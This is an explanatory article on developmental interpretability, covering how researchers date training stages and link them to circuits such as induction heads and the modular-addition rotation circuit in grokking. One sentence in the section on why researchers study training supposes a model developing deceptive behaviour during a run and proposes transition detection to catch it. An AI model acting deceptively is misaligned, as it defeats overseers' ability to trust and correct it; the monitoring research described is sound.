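# Matching training stages to internal circuits in neural networks

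## Training stages, circuits and what a match between them claims

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Most interpretability research examines a finished model to find out how it produces its outputs. Developmental researchers save copies of a model at intervals during training and examine each one to find out when a mechanism appeared and whether its appearance explains a change in what the model can do. Part of the motive is safety, since researchers who track the internal precursors of a dangerous ability might notice the ability while it is still forming.

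Papers in this area typically match a training stage with a change in a structure inside the network. A training stage is a period of training that a stated measure distinguishes from the periods before and after it. A paper may claim only that the stage and the change happen at the same time, or that one causes the other. Much of the difficulty is in establishing cause from evidence about timing.

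### Training, loss and checkpoints

Most of the models studied are transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Large models have billions of them. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, a formula measures their error, and an optimisation procedure, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error.

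That score is the loss. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it was one tenth, the loss is 2.3 nats. BERT and other masked language models fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, but their loss is calculated the same way.

A loss curve plots the average loss against the number of training steps or tokens so far. It usually falls fast and then more and more slowly. Because the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, a model can go from failing to succeeding at some rare task without visibly changing the curve. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a curve without a bump is not evidence that nothing abrupt has happened.

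A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Researchers can run, test and modify it as they would a finished model. Much of the work uses Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and public training data. Companies rarely release training checkpoints for their own models. If two changes happen between consecutive checkpoints, researchers cannot tell from those checkpoints which came first.

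### Heads, neurons, features and circuits

Inside a transformer each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through the layers and collects additions on the way. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the stream h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can read from, turns the fit between the query and the keys into weights that sum to one, and copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much wider one, whose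 entries are called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. Since every component adds its output to the shared stream, a researcher can isolate what one head contributed and remove it.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to unrelated properties. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent a property of the input. Definitions of a feature differ in strictness. Bereska and Gavves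 require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors, while Barez and colleagues require that it both predict the property and causally affect the behaviour linked with it. Under the second definition, a direction that tracks grammatical number perfectly but does not affect the output would not be a feature.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph. The nodes are attention heads, MLPs or features, and the edges show how information flows between them. The best-known example combines two kinds of attention head. One records which token came before each position. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A published circuit may cover only part of what the model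 does on a task.

### Where a stage begins

Researchers have divided training into stages using the loss, the model's behaviour on a test, a measure of internal structure, and the geometry of the loss around the current weights. The main tool for studying this geometry is the local learning coefficient, which measures the effective complexity of the solution. These methods may divide the same training run into different stages.

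Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT models from several random starts and found a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. This fall is a single stage when judged by the loss, but it contained two breaks. First, certain attention heads abruptly began to attend to words grammatically tied to the current one. Then the models' scores turned upward on a test of whether they prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A measure of the complexity of the models' representations, which declined for most of training, rose between these two breaks. The stage therefore begins earlier when dated by the models' internal structure than when dated by their behaviour.

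To locate a break, Chen and colleagues choose the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the measure and Δ a fixed distance, for instance 5,000 steps. The expression compares the change just after t with the change just before it, so its maximum approximates the point of greatest acceleration. A different Δ can move the answer. The direction of the measure matters too: for a score that rises from one plateau to another, the formula picks the start of the climb, whereas for a loss that falls from one plateau to another it picks the point where the fall levels out.

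A network's behaviour can change abruptly even when its internal parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and the abrupt change appeared only in their combined effect. A match between a stage and a structure can also be true by definition, as when a researcher defines the stage by the structure's growth and then reports that the structure grew during that stage. The match is a finding only if the researcher identifies the stage and the structure with separate measurements.

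### Four kinds of evidence for a match

The simplest evidence is that the two changes occur together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads formed in the same window of training in which models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They cautioned that they had only 15 points in time for their large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising, and that a third development might have produced both changes. For example, the model might have learned to chain one layer's output into the next, which induction heads need and other mechanisms might need too.

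Evidence for a match is stronger when a researcher alters the architecture or the data and the changes in behaviour and in the circuit shift together. Olsson and colleagues modified the attention calculation so that induction heads could form more easily. The gain in prediction then came earlier in models with two or more layers, and it also appeared in one-layer models, which had not shown it before. This makes coincidence much less likely, but a common cause is harder to exclude because the modification may also help other mechanisms. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic sequences in which models developed the ability to learn from context only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. Such an experiment can support a match only if it measures the circuit as well as behaviour.

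A third approach is to alter the circuit at one checkpoint. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or an average, and records what the model can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads (a matched control) had little effect. The largest model's remaining ability suggests that something besides the ablated heads contributed.

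Activation patching is a finer operation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) lists it among the field's basic tools. For example, a researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one head, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites that head's output with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the head carries information that affects the answer. Repeating this for each component and token position maps the route the information takes. The swap can also use activity from another checkpoint, provided the two checkpoints still encode information in compatible ways.

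Both operations test the model at a single checkpoint. If a behaviour collapses without a particular head, the model at that checkpoint needs the head, given its other weights. This doesn't show how the behaviour began. The model may first have performed the task in another way and come to rely on this head later, or the head may have formed long before the behaviour, which also required something else to develop. Chen and colleagues add that a component can become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage, even though a network trained without it would have performed well.

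The opposite error is also possible, because a structure can matter for learning and then change its role. Barez and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) in which some induction heads later turned into heads of another type, which came to account for most of the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples. An ablation at the end of training could identify the later heads but miss their earlier stage as induction heads.

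To learn whether a circuit's formation matters, a researcher has to interfere with it. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. The heads did not specialise, and the later jump in grammatical ability did not occur. This is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but it is imperfect because a penalty on attention weights affects everything else that uses those weights. It also takes the most compute, since each test requires new training. One design that needs less training starts several continuations from a single checkpoint and changes one factor in each. Barez and colleagues mention a study of this general kind in which degraded data did permanent harm when used early in training but not when used later.

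### Three senses of "the same circuit"

Every claim that a circuit formed at one checkpoint and persisted to another needs a rule for deciding whether the circuits at the two checkpoints are the same, and researchers have used at least three such rules.

One rule matches circuits by their components. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) located the attention heads that the language model Llama-7B uses to track which object is where, then tested the same heads in three models made by training Llama-7B further. A match of this kind is easy to check but can mislead, because the same head may have a different function after more training.

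Another rule identifies a circuit by the algorithm it carries out. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study worked out the steps of the computation in the finished model, then scored how well earlier checkpoints carried out each step. Individual heads joined and left the circuit during training, but the study found no dramatic shift in the algorithm when they did, and the scores for the heads at the core of the solution stayed above 70%. Because the scores are based on the finished model, they can show whether an earlier checkpoint already used its final algorithm, but they would not identify a different algorithm used in its place.

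Under the loosest rule, a circuit counts as the same if it performs the same function, meaning it gives the same output for the same kind of input, so it can remain the same even if all its parts are replaced. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction in three models with about one billion parameters. The function appeared early, after roughly 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B and 10 billion in OLMo 1B, but the heads that performed it kept changing. Tracing the final heads backwards makes the circuit look complete early, because most of those heads are in place within about 1% of training. A new search at each checkpoint also finds strong heads that later drop out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports similar turnover among the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects.

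Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from findings like these that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays stable, rather than make claims about individual numbered neurons. In practice, anyone who monitors a fixed list of heads during training may see the signal fade while other parts of the network still perform the function.

### Why researchers study training

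Developmental interpretability took its name and programme from an agenda that Hoogland and colleagues set out in 2023. It combined the search for circuits with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates learning to the geometry of the loss. Their working hypothesis was that enough of what is in a network arises in sudden transitions to organise the study of the whole around them, though they did not believe that everything does. The safety argument built on this hypothesis. People can extrapolate from a model's recent behaviour while it changes slowly, but not when it changes suddenly. With a tool that detected transitions, evaluators could know when and where to look, and developers might be able to stop or redirect a run in which deceptive behaviour was taking shape.

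Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of the BERT study, approached the same subject differently. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she compared a trained model to an organism, which biologists understand only through its evolutionary history. Her example is the selective neuron in image classifiers, which responds strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, although inspecting the finished network would have suggested that they were important. Biderman and colleagues, Saphra among them, cite later work that explained the neurons as a leftover of early training.

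Biderman and colleagues want the study of training to let researchers first predict a property of a model before its run ends, then intervene when a run goes wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties people want. Researchers can already predict the overall loss, but there is less evidence that they can predict internal transitions. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all reported early-warning signs come from researchers who analysed a completed mechanism and then looked for traces of it in older checkpoints, and that no one has yet shown that a transition can be predicted from its geometric signature before it occurs.

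## Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

Early in training, the loss curve of a language model with more than one layer has a small bump, where the loss briefly falls faster than it did just before. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form during this period. As far as they knew, nobody had used a circuit to explain an abrupt change in a model's training before. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a case study in their 2026 survey. The 2022 paper also made the bolder claim that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. The evidence for that claim is much better in small models than in large ones.

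### The mechanism on four tokens

Given the text "red fox saw red", with one token per word, a model that performs induction assigns a high probability to "fox" as the next token, because "fox" followed "red" the first time. It does this with two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position before it. At the second position it picks up "red" and adds it to the residual stream, which now records both that the token here is "fox" and that the token before it was "red".
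2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "red" and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the second position.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, "fox", to the final position and raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on what the two compared positions contain. In a one-layer model, the position containing "fox" has no information about the token before it, so no head can identify it as the position that follows "red".

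The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language does not help. This definition can cover more than one mechanism. In GPT-2 they saw signs of another mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the first "red" and passes on its position, and a later head uses that position to attend to the token that follows.

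In a comment printed with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported how closely the heads in a two-layer model follow the textbook rule. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to lowering the loss this recovered. An exact previous-token rule recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained by these rules.

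### Thirty-four models and one window

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Twelve were small models with one to six layers, half with MLPs and half with attention only. Each of these had 200 checkpoints spread over about 10 billion tokens of training. Six were larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The remaining sixteen were versions of the small models trained on a dataset of books, models with a modified attention calculation, and controls for those modified models.

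They measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts early and late tokens in the same text:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The paper averages this score over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The score is negative when context helps, and the paper usually reports the size of the gap. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, in the geometric average. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but others gave similar results.

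"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identifies induction heads with a prefix-matching score, computed on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A second test checks whether the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

In models with more than one layer, the gap grew from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or between about 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The gap then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The timing depends on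 the training recipe, since induction emerged later in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B.

The paper also plots the models' predictions in two dimensions, and the plotted path turns sharply during the window. This is weaker evidence, because principal component analysis, the method used to make the plot, can produce such turns by itself.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs there. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that repeats what followed a word last time would produce that mistake, while a general improvement in language modelling would not obviously do so.

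The 34 runs are not fully independent, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. The same transition occurred in the repeats on books, which reduces this worry. In the small models, the window also overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens of training, when the size of each update increases. Warm-up alone can't cause the bump, because the one-layer model also went through it and had no bump.

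### Moving the window with smeared keys

If induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, then making them easier to form should bring the gain forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the attention calculation, which they call smeared keys. For each head h they replaced the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

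Here α is a number that the model learns separately for each head, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "fox" is almost entirely the key of "red". A head that matches identical tokens will then attend from a later "red" to "fox" without an earlier head to supply information about the previous token, so one layer is enough for induction.

The hypothesis predicts that a one-layer model with smeared keys will go through the transition and that deeper models may do so earlier. If induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the hypothesis. In-context learning appeared in the one-layer model and arrived earlier in deeper ones, although the paper lists smeared-key training runs only for models with one and two layers.

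Olsson and colleagues read the experiment as evidence that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They caution against concluding much from it about large models, where other mechanisms might add to the gain or take over later. Induction heads and the gain could also share a common cause, since any head that benefits from knowing the previous token, such as one that recognises two-word phrases, can use smeared keys.

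### Removing heads one at a time

The paper reports more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads. For each one, Olsson and colleagues ran the model normally and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed as recorded. Because the patterns are fixed, removing a previous-token head does not disturb the induction head that relies on it for matching. The procedure therefore isolates the effect of each head's own output.

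In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all the in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. This result is fairly easy to interpret because, with fixed attention patterns and no MLPs, the model's output is close to a sum of separate contributions from its heads. The only remaining term depends on the current token alone, so it cannot contribute to in-context learning.

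The effects of removing heads are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. An MLP may combine the outputs of two heads and still work with only one, or it may fail because removing a head shifts its inputs, even though the head had no real role. Olsson and colleagues report an unexplained case in a six-layer model, where removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others. Removing most of the heads that were not induction heads also increased the measured in-context learning. They suggest that the damaged model was worse at predicting some tokens without in-context learning, which left more room for context to help, so the score could rise even though the model got worse.

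"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on the larger models. The compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size, since a larger model has more heads and each test takes more compute.

### How strong Olsson and colleagues thought the case was

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for two claims and three kinds of model.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
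|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues added examples of induction heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "blue pear", each labelled with one of four numbers depending on whether it paired a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit. It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Such heads may match similar meanings instead of identical tokens, which would explain how a copying circuit could support more abstract learning.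 But these are a few selected examples, and they rate them as showing only that the idea is plausible.

They also listed reasons for doubt. The first is that the larger models had few checkpoints, spaced so that the number of training steps doubled each time. One checkpoint falls at about 2.15 billion tokens, and for the models with a constant batch size the next would fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only one of these lies inside the window, so the curves cannot show whether the heads appeared shortly before or after the gain in prediction.

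Their second worry is that induction heads and in-context learning may share a cause, such as the model learning to chain its layers. Larger models have more heads, and so more room for other circuits that depend on chaining. The share of in-context learning due to induction heads could therefore shrink as models grow without visibly changing the curves.

Finally, the mechanism may change even while the score stays constant. The 50th token becomes easier to predict throughout training, so for the model to keep a gap of 0.4 nats, its later predictions must keep improving too. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score does not measure. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their argument sounder for the transition than for the end of training. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that some induction heads later change into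 another type lends some support to this concern. They studied learning from a few examples, a narrower ability than the one the 2022 score measures, so both results can be right.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

The 2022 ablations showed what a saved checkpoint relied on. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened while the circuit was forming. Their method, clamping, overwrites chosen activations at every training step with the values they would have if one part of the circuit worked perfectly. The network then has to learn only what is missing, and its loss curve shows whether the loss still drops abruptly.

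The model was a transformer with two attention-only layers of eight heads each. Every training sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, for which the model had to supply the label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context. Accuracy first plateaued at about 50%, when the model had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss fell abruptly, induction heads emerged, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

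A simple calculation shows why a circuit with several parts may form abruptly. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a, b and c, and the target is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

and gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

with matching expressions for b and c. If all three start near zero, then bc is tiny and a hardly moves. The same holds for the others, so the loss stays on a plateau until the three have grown enough to speed one another up. If b and c are already 1, the rate becomes 1 − a. The loss then falls smoothly from the first step. Singh and colleagues worked this out for three vectors and used it as a guide: a part of the circuit that learns smoothly when everything else is in place probably has no further interacting parts inside it.

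For the main experiment they kept a single head in the second layer.

| Supplied by clamping | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
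| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Small plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

From this they concluded that the abrupt drop comes from three interacting parts, matching the numbered steps above: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the answer to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. No clamp left the previous-token step as the only one to be learned, so the evidence for that part is less direct and rests on how much the curve changed when they supplied it.

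The drop came later when the data made either part of the circuit, matching or copying, harder to learn. Matching took longer to learn with more kinds of character, which did not slow copying, while copying took much longer with more possible labels, which did not affect matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit, and no one could have told them apart from the loss curve alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

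These results strengthen the 2022 account of the bump. The parts of an induction circuit can produce an abrupt drop without the network first developing a general ability to combine layers that also supports other circuits. Even so, part of the difficulty was getting the layers to work together. Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a fully trained network and trained a new second layer with it. The new layer learned far faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when they came from different ones, because the second layer has to find where in the residual stream the first one writes. In a language model, solving that problem might also help other circuits, so a shared cause remains possible there.

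Singh and colleagues also found a weakness in removing one head at a time, the method behind the strongest 2022 results. In the full network, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. The network reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head, and did about as well with only the other seven. When they trained networks with just one working second-layer head, each of the eight could learn the task alone, although more slowly. A small effect from removing a head therefore doesn't show that the head plays no part in induction. For the 2022 findings, this means that removing heads one at a time is more likely to understate than to exaggerate what redundant induction heads do.

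The same experiments show a limit of measurements taken from checkpoints alone. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run, substituted perfect matching in each one and recorded the loss. This gave them a progress measure, a continuous quantity meant to track the growth of one part, in this case copying. Copying emerged abruptly by this measure, but it improved smoothly when the network was trained with matching clamped. The checkpoints could not show that copying was delayed in the ordinary run until the other parts had developed.

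### Nineteen pseudo-parameters, three of which grow

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the setting enough to prove what training does. Their model receives N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and must produce that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each layer's output goes into its own fixed section of the residual stream, so the outputs don't overlap.

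The model has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of the item vectors. Muşat and colleagues proved that training explores very little of this space if the weights start at zero, each update uses the average over all possible data, and the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, the weights always keep a fixed pattern, described completely by 19 numbers that they call pseudo-parameters. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the data distribution unchanged, so it must leave the average update unchanged too, and very few matrices have that property. When the researchers trained the model on ordinary random batches, the weights ended up with the predicted pattern.

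Only three of the 19 became large:

- α₃ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β₂ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ₃ copies that label to the output.

Together they form an induction head, and they match the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. Muşat and colleagues then held the other 16 at zero and trained only these three. The loss curve was nearly the same, but the loss fell slightly sooner. In this task, at least, the induction head did not need any other way of using the context in order to form.

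They also proved that the three always emerge in reverse order, with copying first, then matching, and attention to the previous item last. A number "emerges" when it first exceeds one half. The order follows from the strength of the training signal each part receives. Before either head has learned anything, both average over the context. The correct label is part of that average, so copying the average to the output already lowers the loss a little, with a signal proportional to 1/N. Once copying works, the second layer can lower the loss further by attending to the right label. The first layer's uniform average gives each label a faint trace of the item before it, and the signal for matching that trace is proportional to 1/N². Once matching works, the first layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly.

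The total time to form the circuit grows as N², so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should make it take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues ran simulations that followed the predicted curve. They suggest, but did not test, that this may help explain why in-context learning develops more readily on text where items recur in clusters, since clustering shortens the distance between an item and its last appearance.

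The study firmly supports the 2022 paper's claim that forming an induction head can account for an abrupt gain in in-context learning. It provides less evidence about shared causes, because the separated residual stream makes layers much easier to combine and the task requires no other circuits. The results on order and timing depend on further assumptions, including mutually perpendicular input vectors and a query that always refers to the last pair.

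### Ordering the data to bring the circuit forward

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, returned to natural text. They divided induction into the same three steps, binding, matching and transport, and tested each one separately during training. Binding, the previous-token step, became usable first and matching later, which is the opposite of the order that Muşat and colleagues proved. This is probably because knowing the previous token helps to predict ordinary text even without an induction head, whereas in the synthetic task it is useful only as part of one.

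Since matching was the bottleneck, they looked for training text that would teach it. MDA scores training examples by their influence on chosen components of a model, and they applied it to the components responsible for matching. Examples chosen with a checkpoint where matching was still forming helped more than examples chosen with a later one where it already worked. After 1.2 billion tokens, the examples chosen with the earlier checkpoint gave a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) 2.57% lower overall.

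The main experiment trained a model of 1.485 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The curriculum run began with 1.2 billion tokens of selected text, first examples that exercised the whole path and then examples concentrated on matching, before switching to ordinary sampling. A comparison run used ordinary sampling throughout and drew on the same collection of text. Matching formed earlier under the curriculum, and the model reached the ordinary run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens. It was still ahead at 100 billion.

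In a separate study, Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained models of 160 million parameters on the same selected examples in different orders. Training on whole-path examples first and matching examples second gave better results than mixing the two kinds or reversing the order. So the benefit doesn't come only from selecting better text.

This extends the logic of the smeared-key experiment to a much larger model with an unmodified architecture. The researchers changed something that should affect when the circuit forms, and both the circuit and the model's predictions improved earlier. The result is weaker evidence about what caused the later advantage. Text that trains matching may teach other things too, and the main comparison measures overall prediction, which includes much besides in-context learning. In the comparison of checkpoints for scoring, perplexity fell by only 1.30% on passages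 where a word recurs after several different continuations. Those passages depend more on induction than ordinary text does, so if faster matching were the main source of the gain, the larger improvement might have been expected there.

In the 160-million-parameter study, the better order helped with mathematics and code but not with web text. Models from both arms answered questions about facts from the web pages much better when given the relevant passage, which indicates that they could read from context but lacked the facts themselves. Chen, Cheng and colleagues also cite Sabry and Belz (2026), who separate the signatures of induction heads from actual gains in in-context learning.

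## How a circuit for modular addition grows before test accuracy rises

In grokking, a network learns the rule behind its training examples long after it has fit them. It soon answers every training example correctly, but its accuracy on unseen examples (test accuracy) stays low for many more passes through the same data before rising, often abruptly. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network computes its answers, then used that knowledge to measure the computation growing while test accuracy was still low.

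Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network receives two numbers and an equals sign and must predict the sum. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each update used the whole training set, so one epoch was one update. Training accuracy reached 100% early on, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

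### Addition by rotation

The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Angles wrap round after a full turn, just as numbers modulo 113 wrap round after 112. Here is the computation for 60 + 70 at frequency 14:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of both angles. Since 60 × 14 = 840, which is seven times 113 plus 49, the angle for 60 is 49/113 of a turn, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The angle for 70 is 76/113 of a turn, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884.
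2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values using the identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.786

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.619

   These are the cosine and sine of 12/113 of a turn.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

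The angle for 17 is also 12/113 of a turn, so the answer 17 gets the maximum score of 1. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency hardly separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. With equal weights, they give these scores for 60 + 70:

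| Frequency k | c = 17 (correct) | c = 9 or 25 | c = 1 or 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to one frequency each. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the output except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the sines and cosines of a + b, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than guessing at random. Networks trained with four other random seeds learned the same algorithm with different sets of three or four frequencies.

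### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used these deletions to define two progress measures that track the circuit through training. Both begin by rewriting the output scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies remain, along with a constant. It falls when the circuit can solve the task by itself.
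- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are missing. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few does little damage to a network that has memorised. The loss rises once the network relies on the circuit even for examples it has already memorised.

Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the main run into three phases, after which the curves are stable.

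| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was changing how it produced its answers while its training and test losses barely moved. Test performance jumped only during cleanup, when the network lost the memorised solution. Until then, the memorised solution interfered with the circuit's answers on new pairs. With only the key frequencies kept, the network became accurate on those pairs earlier in training than the intact network did. The phases overlap a little, since the circuit was still improving during cleanup.

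Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup occurred in the same order in all five seeds. Memorisation ended at around 1,400 epochs in each run, but the timing of the other two stages varied.

### The pressure from weight decay

Once a network has memorised its training set, the training loss does little to change its weights. In these runs, weight decay continued to change them by shrinking every weight slightly at each update. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the rotation circuit needs, so weight decay favours the circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell steadily during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, as this explanation predicts.

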